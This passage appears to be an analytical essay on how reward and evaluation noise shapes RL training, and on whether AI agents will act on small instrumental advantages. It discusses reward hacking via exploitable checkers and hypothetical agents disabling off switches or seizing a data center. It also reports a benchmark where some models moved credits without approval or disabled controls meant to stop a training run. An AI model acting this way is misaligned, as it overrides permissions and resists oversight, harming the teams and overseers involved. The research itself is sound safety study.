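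GRPO itself also favors whatever is already common. Rad and colleagues show that if several correct ways earn the same reward, the one with the largest starting share eventually replaces the others. A larger starting share can also outweigh a small advantage in score for a while. Suppose the database agent's two kinds of plan score 71 and 70, but many of its drafts fail, so the average over all drafts is 35. GRPO changes each kind's log-probability in proportion to its share times the amount by which its score exceeds the average, which is 36 points for the better kind and 35 for the other. The better kind therefore becomes rarer relative to the other at first if its share is less than 35/36, or 97%, of the other's. This reverses once nearly all drafts work, but by then the better kind may be so rare that it recovers very slowly. Real networks don't store a separate number for each way of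 answering, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

### Experiments with a deliberately unreliable checker

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming tasks. They checked each program with unit tests, then randomly flipped the verdict with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 tasks on the first attempt.

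| J | Incorrect programs that pass | Correct programs that fail | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The last row shows that training can make a modest difference in average reward decisive. Correct programs passed 50% of the time and incorrect ones 60%. An agent using these verdicts to choose once between a correct and an incorrect program, with ties broken at random, would still pick the correct one 45% of the time. After training on the same verdicts, the model almost never wrote a correct program. Answers that ran past the length limit may have contributed, because they received no reward even if they were correct up to that point.

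The results support the claim that training changes direction at J = 0 better than the claim that noise affects only its speed. The noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that 1,410 updates are too few to show whether those runs ever would.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues connect this to the rate of learning near perfect accuracy, but their formulas for that stage predict the opposite order. The growth equation explains the difference better. It predicts that, if all tasks are equally hard, a model with 12.8% accuracy learns at 52% of the clean speed when all errors are false negatives, but at 23% when all are false positives. Most programs are incorrect at that stage, so false positives add much more variation to the rewards. The measured improvements were 40% and 22%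 of the clean improvement. The equation is less accurate at J = 0.7, where it predicts 52% and the measured improvement was 73%.

### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Without a penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward always takes the action with the highest average score, however small its lead. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, with average scores R_A and R_B. If the policy chooses A with probability p, its expected reward is p·R_A + (1 − p)·R_B. This is a straight line in p, so its maximum is at p = 1 whenever R_A is larger than R_B.

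Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) under the new policy π. With a penalty of weight β, training maximizes

> Σ π(y)·R(y) − β · Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where R(y) is the average score of action y and the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every action:

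> R(y) − β·(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) = constant.

Solving for π gives

> π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β).

The penalty therefore produces a softmax choice with temperature β, weighted by the starting probabilities. Physicists call this a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026). For two actions, the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in average score. If the better action has a 1-point advantage and starts at even odds, it reaches a 95% probability only if β is below about 0.34 points. If it starts at 1%, β must be below about 0.13 points.

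Fresh noise that averages zero doesn't affect this formula, since R is an average. Random flips of pass-or-fail verdicts do, because they shrink the difference in average reward. An action that succeeds with probability v earns f + J·v on average. The constant f cancels, so the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by e^(JΔ/β), where Δ is now the difference in success rates. In units of true reward, the temperature is β/J. Suppose one plan succeeds 71% of the time and another 70%, with even starting odds and β = 0.01. The better plan's final share is 73% with a perfect checker, 62% with J = 0.5 and 52% with J = 0.1, and more training won't raise these shares.

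Zero-mean noise still matters in GRPO because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If errors make that standard deviation 10 points, a 1-point advantage becomes 0.1, so the temperature in points is 10β. With β = 0.04, the better plan's share settles at 92%. If the errors made the standard deviation 100 points, the share would settle at 56%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) proves that GRPO with a KL penalty raises a model's success rate above its starting level until it settles at a fixed value. Rad and colleagues extend this result to noisy checkers. Final accuracy is higher than starting accuracy if J is positive, the same if J is zero and lower if J is negative. As the penalty's weight, β, shrinks, the outcome approaches the all-or-nothing result of training without a penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*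 (2026) also concludes that any advantage in average reward outweighs closeness to the starting model if β is small enough. A KL penalty therefore limits how decisive a small advantage becomes, but only if developers use one, and Rad and colleagues set β to zero in their own experiments.

### Limits from batches and training time

Each update uses a limited number of answers, so chance affects which kind of answer spreads. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of answers in a group, as they do with averaged scores.

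The learning rate determines how much this luck affects the final policy. In the example with one plan of each kind per round, suppose training stops once the database agent chooses one kind with 95% probability. With η = 0.01, this happens when one kind's total score is 294 points ahead. That is the stopping rule of Wald's test from the previous section, so training takes about 265 rounds on average and ends up favoring the worse kind 5% of the time. With η = 0.1, a lead of 29 points is enough, and training ends up favoring the worse kind about 40% of the time. If the better kind's advantage were a tenth as large, keeping the error rate at 5% would require a learning rate of 0.001 and a hundred times as many rounds.

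How fast a model learns also depends on how often it already gets the answer right. With a perfect checker, the growth equation implies that a model learns about 127 times more slowly when 1% of its answers are correct than when half are. If none are correct, training has nothing to reinforce. In experiments from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the original Qwen2-7B plateaued for about 40 updates before improving rapidly, while a version that had received helpful fine-tuning improved at once. With Qwen3-8B, the fine-tuned version reached 100% and the original stayed at zero. When a kind of plan is rare and has only a small advantage, training has few examples of it to reinforce and only a weak signal in their favor.

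### Random errors in practice

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. It concludes that random errors mostly slow learning down, although they also lower the final accuracy if training has a fixed length or a KL penalty.

The best-known example is *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, in which Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on math problems without a KL penalty and reversed the rewards for all answers to a random 40% of questions. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for accurate rewards. Flipping 40% of verdicts gives J = 0.2, so the growth equation predicts slower learning in the right direction. Training failed when 50% were flipped, which makes J zero.

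*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) explains why the training signal remains usable when all the rewards in some groups are reversed. Reversing a group flips the sign of every normalized reward in it. If this happens with probability q, the average signal is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q times the clean one, so it still points in the right direction for any q below one half. In the paper's programming experiments with Qwen3 8B, reversing up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. These differences were smaller than the uncertainty. At 40%, performance fell substantially.

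Lv and colleagues expected errors in individual answers to matter less than reversals of whole groups. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite at an error rate of 10%, but they ran most settings only once or twice. GRPO normalizes each group separately, so two kinds of error with the same J can have different effects.

J also doesn't explain differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of rewards, even though J was still 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise reports that tolerance for bad rewards depends on how well a model already handles the task. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no limit on how far one update could move the policy, which may account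 for part of the drop.

The result for Qwen-2.5-7B is weaker evidence of averaging than it looks. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model for using common reasoning phrases, without checking its answers, and it reached 70.2%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from bringing out abilities the model already had, which doesn't require accurate rewards. Gupta and Joshi add that related Qwen models may have seen the MATH-500 problems before.

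These experiments also tested fairly large differences. With 40% of verdicts flipped, correct answers score 0.6 on average and incorrect ones 0.4, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. The database agent's advantage is 0.1 standard deviations, so detecting it as reliably would take about 17 times as many independent scores.

### Errors that training amplifies

Wrong reference answers are a persistent error, because a model that returns to the same question gets the same wrong verdict. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose reference answers were the model's own earlier mistakes. Accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than with correct references, and about the same as when the model was rewarded only for the format of its answers. Methods designed to correct for random noise did not help.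 Ordinary human mistakes also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a widely used set of database queries and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Outcomes are worse when a model can learn to produce an error that earns a reward. Rad and colleagues assume that all incorrect answers pass equally often. Suppose a checker rejects nearly every incorrect answer but always accepts one rare kind. Its overall false-positive rate is close to zero and J is close to 1. But if correct answers pass only 95% of the time, the rare kind has the highest average reward, so it spreads under the replicator equation. As it spreads, the false-positive rate rises and J falls. Measuring either one before training would not have revealed the problem.

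Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on arithmetic problems with exactly computable answers. Their checker accepted any answer with a particular surface feature, even if the answer was wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 85.6% with an exact checker, 64.3% when the checker accepted one such feature, and 0.6% when it accepted another. In the milder case, the model added the feature to mostly correct work, so nearly every answer passed and the model had little left to learn from. In the severe case, the feature tended to appear with a way of working that produced wrong results, and training reinforced both.

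Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome can largely be predicted from how common the feature is at the start and whether answers that contain it are better or worse than average. Common features cause collapse if they go with worse answers and a plateau if they go with better ones. Rare features that go with worse answers tend to disappear. The overall error rate is a much weaker predictor. For example, a checker that accepted approximate answers on both sides of the right one led to a plateau. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model toward consistent over- or underestimates.

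Wrongly rejecting correct answers did far less damage. Even when the checker at first rejected almost everything the model wrote, the model learned to present its answers in a form the checker accepted, and then improved at the task.

Whether a model finds an exploitable error is partly luck. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge model graded math problems pass or fail, and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed. They also cite a study of incomplete programming tests in which false positives inflated the training reward but did not spread or reduce accuracy on other tests. An error that a model can't reliably reproduce behaves more like noise.

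Occasional accurate scores can help. When Egashira and colleagues used an exact checker on every tenth update, training that would otherwise have plateaued mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse required an exact checker on every second update. In most cases the model still learned the rewarded feature, but combined it with correct reasoning.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a harmless verbal habit in its models to a reward that favored mentions of mythical creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the reward belonged to an optional "Nerdy" personality and was meant to identify good answers. Mentions of goblins rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started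 training and showed another increase. The case shows that training can turn an unintended preference into a habit, but the size of the original scoring error isn't public, so we can't tell how small a preference would be enough.

The database agent's 1-point advantage is just as vulnerable. With the earlier scorer, which underrates plans with the extra budget by 2 points, such plans are chosen in 47% of single comparisons but almost never after long training without a penalty. If the scorer overrates them by 2 points instead, the trained agent almost always chooses them, and would do so even if they were a point worse. Long training leads the agent to choose the plans that score higher on average, even when they do so only because of persistent error.

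## What follows for the claim that AI systems will act on small instrumental advantages?

Although resources and survival are useful, we can expect an AI agent to act on a small instrumental advantage only if that advantage is large compared with the errors that remain when the agent compares two actions. This is most likely when the agent can add a useful step to a plan it already prefers, and least likely when it chooses between plans that differ in many other ways. In a 2026 benchmark, AI agents took useful shortcuts in about 5% of runs, but either weak preferences or noisy judgment could produce such a rate.

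### The argument and its premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some actions, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, have a higher expected value for most goals.
2. Strongly optimized systems choose the action with the highest expected value.
3. Strongly optimized systems will therefore take such actions, even when the advantage is small.

In the best-known statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, from 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says in one sentence that certain things would help agents reach their goals and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and argues that the second doesn't follow from the first. For example, money helps with most people's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it,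 because they also care about other things.

Noise is a different reason that one of the two claims doesn't imply the other. Even an agent with a single goal and no scruples can fail to take the better action if it can't tell which action is better.

### Is power useful for most goals?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the first premise. He considers an agent that has randomly generated goals and always maximizes expected value. He counts one option as giving the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. Tarsney proves that if option A allows everything that option B allows and more, the agent is more likely to choose A than B. If A widens the range in every direction, for instance by raising the chance of success at any goal, the agent chooses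 A with probability 1.

Tarsney leaves open how much more likely the first kind of choice is. A simple case shows that the difference can be small. Suppose B lets the agent pick any of 10 outcomes, A offers the same 10 and one more, and the agent's values for the outcomes are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The extra outcome has a 1 in 11 chance of being the best. Otherwise A and B are equally good, and the agent picks between them at random. So it chooses A about 55% of the time, even with no error in its scores.

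Many options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are 10 possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the rest at 8.3% each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the others fine prefers the first option. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of random agents in all such cases. The prediction that agents will seek power is more useful for agents that could gain nearly absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the goal.

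The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more skeptical conclusion in 2024. In Gallow's model, an agent's desires for the possible outcomes are independent random draws from symmetric distributions, so neither of two one-off actions is more likely to be the better one. Gallow finds a bias toward choices that leave more choices open later, and another toward preserving the agent's current desires. But Gallow still concludes, in a passage quoted in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), that we should give no better than even odds to such an agent promoting its own survival.

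Tarsney's result for survival is more favorable because it assumes that a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, so survival only adds options. The assumption is an idealization, because if developers plan to replace an agent with a better one, the old agent can't produce that outcome by staying on and doing nothing.

Clark replies to Gallow that the incentive to survive doesn't depend on a distribution of goals. If a goal takes time to reach, a shutdown before then makes success less likely. But Clark concedes that a direction without a magnitude "yields an incentive, not a prediction."

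### The noise objection

Even if the first premise is true, the noise objection applies to the second. By the earlier formula for two actions, the agent chooses the better one only slightly more than half the time if its advantage is much smaller than the errors that the two scores don't share. So knowing that an action has the higher expected value is not enough to predict that the agent will take it.

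This applies even to Tarsney's strongest result. Suppose an extra computing budget raises the database agent's chance of success from 70% to 71% whatever its goal is, and success is worth 100 points. An agent with exact scores always takes the budget, but one whose scores have independent 10-point errors takes it only 53% of the time.

The objection offers little reassurance about safety. Noise moves the chance of each kind of action toward its share of the agent's drafts, whether or not the action is harmful. If half of the drafts involve acquiring resources, a very noisy agent will acquire resources about half the time. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The objection weakens the prediction that almost every strongly optimized system will act on a small advantage, but the risk can be high even if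 that prediction is wrong.

### Four replies to the objection

Some instrumental advantages are large. If someone shuts down the database agent before it finishes, the result is worth 0 points instead of 70. That difference is seven times the typical error, so noise would reverse the choice less than once in a million times. This supports the claim that AI systems will act on large instrumental advantages, but not that they will act on small ones.

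Large gains also tend to bring large risks, which can leave only a small net advantage. Suppose that seizing control of the whole data center has a two-in-three chance of success, and that the agent would gain 30 points if it succeeded and lose 57 if it failed. The expected gain is 1 point. High stakes also make errors in the estimate larger. If the agent overestimates the chance of success by 10 percentage points, it will estimate the expected gain at 9.7 points.

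The size of the advantage also depends on how far ahead the agent's goals extend. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a player who cares most about winning the timed chess game in progress shouldn't spend time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Similarly, if the database agent cares only about the current migration, the budget's usefulness for later tasks gives it no reason to want the budget.

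A second reply, which is correct, is that slight preferences add up over many decisions. But the database agent takes the extra budget only about 6% more often than it would by tossing a coin, and a small bias in its scores could make it turn the budget down more often than it takes it.

Repetition matters more when an action is hard to undo. Suppose 1% of an agent's drafts would permanently disable its off switch, and the agent makes 100 independent decisions, each from a fresh set of 100 drafts. If these drafts have no advantage over the others, the agent has a 63% chance of disabling the switch at least once. If they have a 1-point advantage and the scores have 10-point errors, the chance rises to 72%. The small advantage adds about 9 percentage points, but most of the danger comes from giving a noisy agent many opportunities to take an irreversible step.

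Repeated scoring and training can reduce fresh noise, and training can turn a small difference in average reward into a nearly certain choice. But neither removes persistent error, and training strengthens an advantage only if the reward includes it. If each reward for the database agent measures only how well the current migration went, the budget's usefulness for later tasks adds nothing to the reward. If requesting the budget also delays the migration slightly, training will teach the agent not to request it. A reward that covered a year of work could instead teach the agent to request the budget.

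Training might also give the agent a lasting goal that makes survival useful in situations it has never faced. Clark describes a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that an agent with a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The argument is theoretical, and it doesn't establish that the agent will estimate small advantages accurately in that situation, since training hasn't averaged out the errors in comparisons the agent has never made.

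Better models may make smaller errors. For the better of two plans to be chosen 95% of the time when its advantage is 1 point, the error must fall from 10 points to about 0.43. If evaluation keeps improving, advantages that are now too small to decide a choice could start to decide it, and there is no general argument that this can't happen.

Even as evaluators become more accurate, small instrumental advantages could be slow to influence what an AI does. Real differences among plans can outweigh a small average advantage even when the scores are exact. As models get better at drafting and filtering plans, the remaining candidates may also become closer in value, so errors would have to shrink faster than those differences for small advantages to decide the choice. Estimates of distant benefits may improve last, because an agent rarely sees whether they were right.

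### Adding a useful step to a plan

An instrumental advantage can come from one extra step or from a completely different plan, and noise affects the two cases differently.

If the agent compares a migration plan with the same plan plus a request for more computing power, its errors about the migration cancel, and a 1-point advantage can win 92% of the time, as in the earlier example. But if the extra step is to disable a cost control, the agent must also estimate whether the step will work, whether anyone will notice, and what will happen if they do. The errors about the migration still cancel, but the error about the step could easily be 20 points, in which case a 1-point advantage would win only about 51% of the time.

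If the agent instead compares two plans with different migration designs, real differences between the designs can easily outweigh the benefit of the extra budget, even when the scores are exact.

Agents that work step by step often face choices of the first kind, such as whether to keep a password or request a larger quota. The argument from small advantages is therefore strongest for low-risk acquisitions that take little effort during an ongoing task, and weakest for a switch to a very different strategy, such as taking over the data center. Many small acquisitions could still add up to a lot of power if nobody reverses them.

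### Unusual actions and unreliable scores

A scorer may be less reliable on instrumentally useful actions because they are unusual. Suppose 95 of an agent's 100 plans are ordinary, with 10-point errors, and the other five acquire resources in unfamiliar ways, with 15-point errors. If all the plans are equally good, one of the five gets the highest score about 24% of the time. With equal errors, that figure would be 5%, and making the five plans 1 point better would raise it only to about 6%. With the larger errors, one of the five would get the highest score about 13% of the time even if each were worth 5 points less than the ordinary plans.

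A cautious selection rule can have the opposite effect. When all the plans are equally good and the agent subtracts three times the size of the error from each score, one of the five unusual plans wins only 2% to 3% of the time. In both cases, the agent's apparent attitude to resources comes from how it handles uncertainty, not from how useful they are.

Some instrumentally useful actions are common. Requests for more computing power are routine, so a scorer may judge them accurately. Attempts to avoid shutdown are rarer in ordinary work, but safety training may include many examples of them. The scorer might then consistently give them lower scores, which would reflect a bias or a deliberate part of its values rather than noise.

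### Optimal and nearly optimal policies

Some support for the first premise comes from theorems about optimal policies. In 2021, Alexander Turner and co-authors proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Clark points out that the theorem concerns most reward functions under those assumptions, not all.

An optimal policy always takes the better action, however small its advantage, but a nearly optimal policy doesn't have to. The database agent chooses the worse of its two plans 47% of the time and loses 1 point each time, so it falls short of the optimum by only 0.47 points on average. That is excellent performance on a 100-point scale, even though the agent hardly favors resources. A policy that may fall short by ε can choose the worse action every time if the better one's advantage is ε or less. We therefore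 can't use a proof about optimal policies to predict how a nearly optimal one will choose between such close options.

A 2022 theorem by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli covers a broader class of decision-makers, those that designers can redirect by changing a parameter that represents the goal. Clark notes that this theorem, too, describes tendencies across many goals and not the behavior of any particular agent. Such a tendency can persist despite noise, because a noisy agent is still slightly more likely to choose the better action. But we can't tell how strong the tendency is just from knowing that it exists.

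Turner has since argued that we can't predict an AI's behavior from facts about which plans succeed without also making assumptions about how the AI generates and weighs plans. In the earlier calculations, with 100 drafts and 10-point errors, selection multiplies the odds of a plan with a 1-point advantage by about 1.28 if such plans are rare. Drafting such plans twice as often would roughly double the odds, a much larger effect. And if an agent discards every draft that it recognizes as breaking a rule, it will never choose one of those drafts, however useful.

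Tarsney also considers agents that are averse to seeking power. Because an agent might have such an aversion, we cannot be certain what it will do. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the average lean toward power may remain. However, developers do know something about the systems they train and can try to create an aversion on purpose. An aversion worth 2 points would outweigh the database agent's 1-point advantage.

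### When correcting a small mistake pays

A capable agent might notice that it chooses inconsistently and correct this. *Coherence arguments* show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can give up things it values and get nothing in return. For example, an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples would pay a little for each trade and end up with the fruit it started with and less money. A noisy agent can lose in a similar way if it pays for extra computing power one day and gives it up the next.

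Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that such losses create pressure toward consistency. The agent may reform itself, its makers may improve it, or more consistent rivals may replace it. But nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and an incentive to change doesn't guarantee change. Humans, for example, are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

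AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary of the debate, lists conditions that probably have to hold before the pressure changes an agent. For example, the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the realistic loss must be large enough to make fixing it a priority. The pressure may often be too weak to matter.

Missing a small advantage causes a tiny loss that is hard to detect, so an agent may reasonably leave a near-tie unresolved. The incentive to resolve it falls quickly as the advantage Δ shrinks, because the possible gain is proportional to Δ while the number of scores needed grows as 1/Δ². The gain per score therefore shrinks roughly as Δ³. If the advantage is ten times smaller, each score is worth about a thousand times less.

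This reasoning applies to checking one decision at a time. An improvement that makes all future scores more accurate could be worthwhile even if its benefit for each decision is tiny. Developers also have reasons to improve evaluation that are unrelated to near-ties, such as avoiding large mistakes. As a side effect, small advantages could then decide what an AI does.

Grace adds in the 2022 essay that commercial pressure may not favor agents that take every useful opportunity. A system can promote a goal in most situations without searching for new ways to achieve it. If stronger optimization causes unwanted side effects, customers may prefer a system that optimizes less, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

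### The Instrumental Choices benchmark

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how often language models take useful shortcuts that conflict with their instructions. They built seven tasks in simulated workplaces, where an agent could read files and run commands. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team was about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent could move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent could save a training run by disabling the controls that were about to stop the run.

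The researchers ran ten models three times on each task under eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. Software recorded what each agent did, and a review led to corrections in two cases. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The reported totals and differences imply the following counts.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works (baseline) | 4 |
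| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes, with existential framing | 3 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but not useful | 1 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Usefulness clearly mattered, since agents permitted to use the shortcut took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. But these advantages were not small. The effect was largest when the official procedure was blocked and the shortcut could determine whether the agent finished the task or failed.

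Higher stakes had no effect, but the official procedure still worked in those runs, so the shortcut added little to the chance of success. Raising the value of success multiplies that small addition, but the product may still be small. Agents could therefore be weighing expected value and still show no effect of higher stakes. A fairer test would combine high stakes with a blocked procedure.

The models differed widely in how often they took the shortcut. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The project's website, *Instrumental Choices*, reports 6.5% for Kimi K2.6, 4.2% for MiniMax M2.7, 2.4% for GLM 5.1 and 1.8% for Qwen 3.5. The remaining four cases came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. At least two of these seem to be mistakes by the scoring software, which flagged Sonnet for commands that only read files.

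In one task, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 were both 500 credits short after trying the official procedure. GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished, while GLM 5.1 took the credits from another team. In a follow-up on three tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking rules reduced this to 4 of 18. These results fit Turner's point that how an agent weighs its plans matters as well as which plans would work.

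An overall rate can't show whether an agent has a weak preference or judges its options noisily. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 5% of runs. By the formula for two options, it might rate the shortcut 23 points below the alternative with 10-point errors, or 2.3 points below with 1-point errors. Or it might think of the shortcut in only a tenth of the runs and take it in half of those. Persistent error could also produce the same average, if the agent always takes the shortcut on a few tasks and never on the rest. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, so the average hides large differences between situations.

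Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the behavior doesn't reveal the models' goals or confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. They reviewed what the agents did and wrote, and found support for a deliberate shortcut toward the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those 83, the agent tried the official procedure first. This makes random slips an unlikely explanation for most cases, but it doesn't show how accurately the agents compared the shortcut with stopping and reporting the problem.

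Changing the shortcut's benefit in small, known steps could separate the first two explanations. If the benefit rose by 2.3 points, the agent with 1-point errors would take the shortcut 50% of the time, and the agent with 10-point errors 7% of the time. Running each task far more than three times would also show how much of the error changes from run to run.
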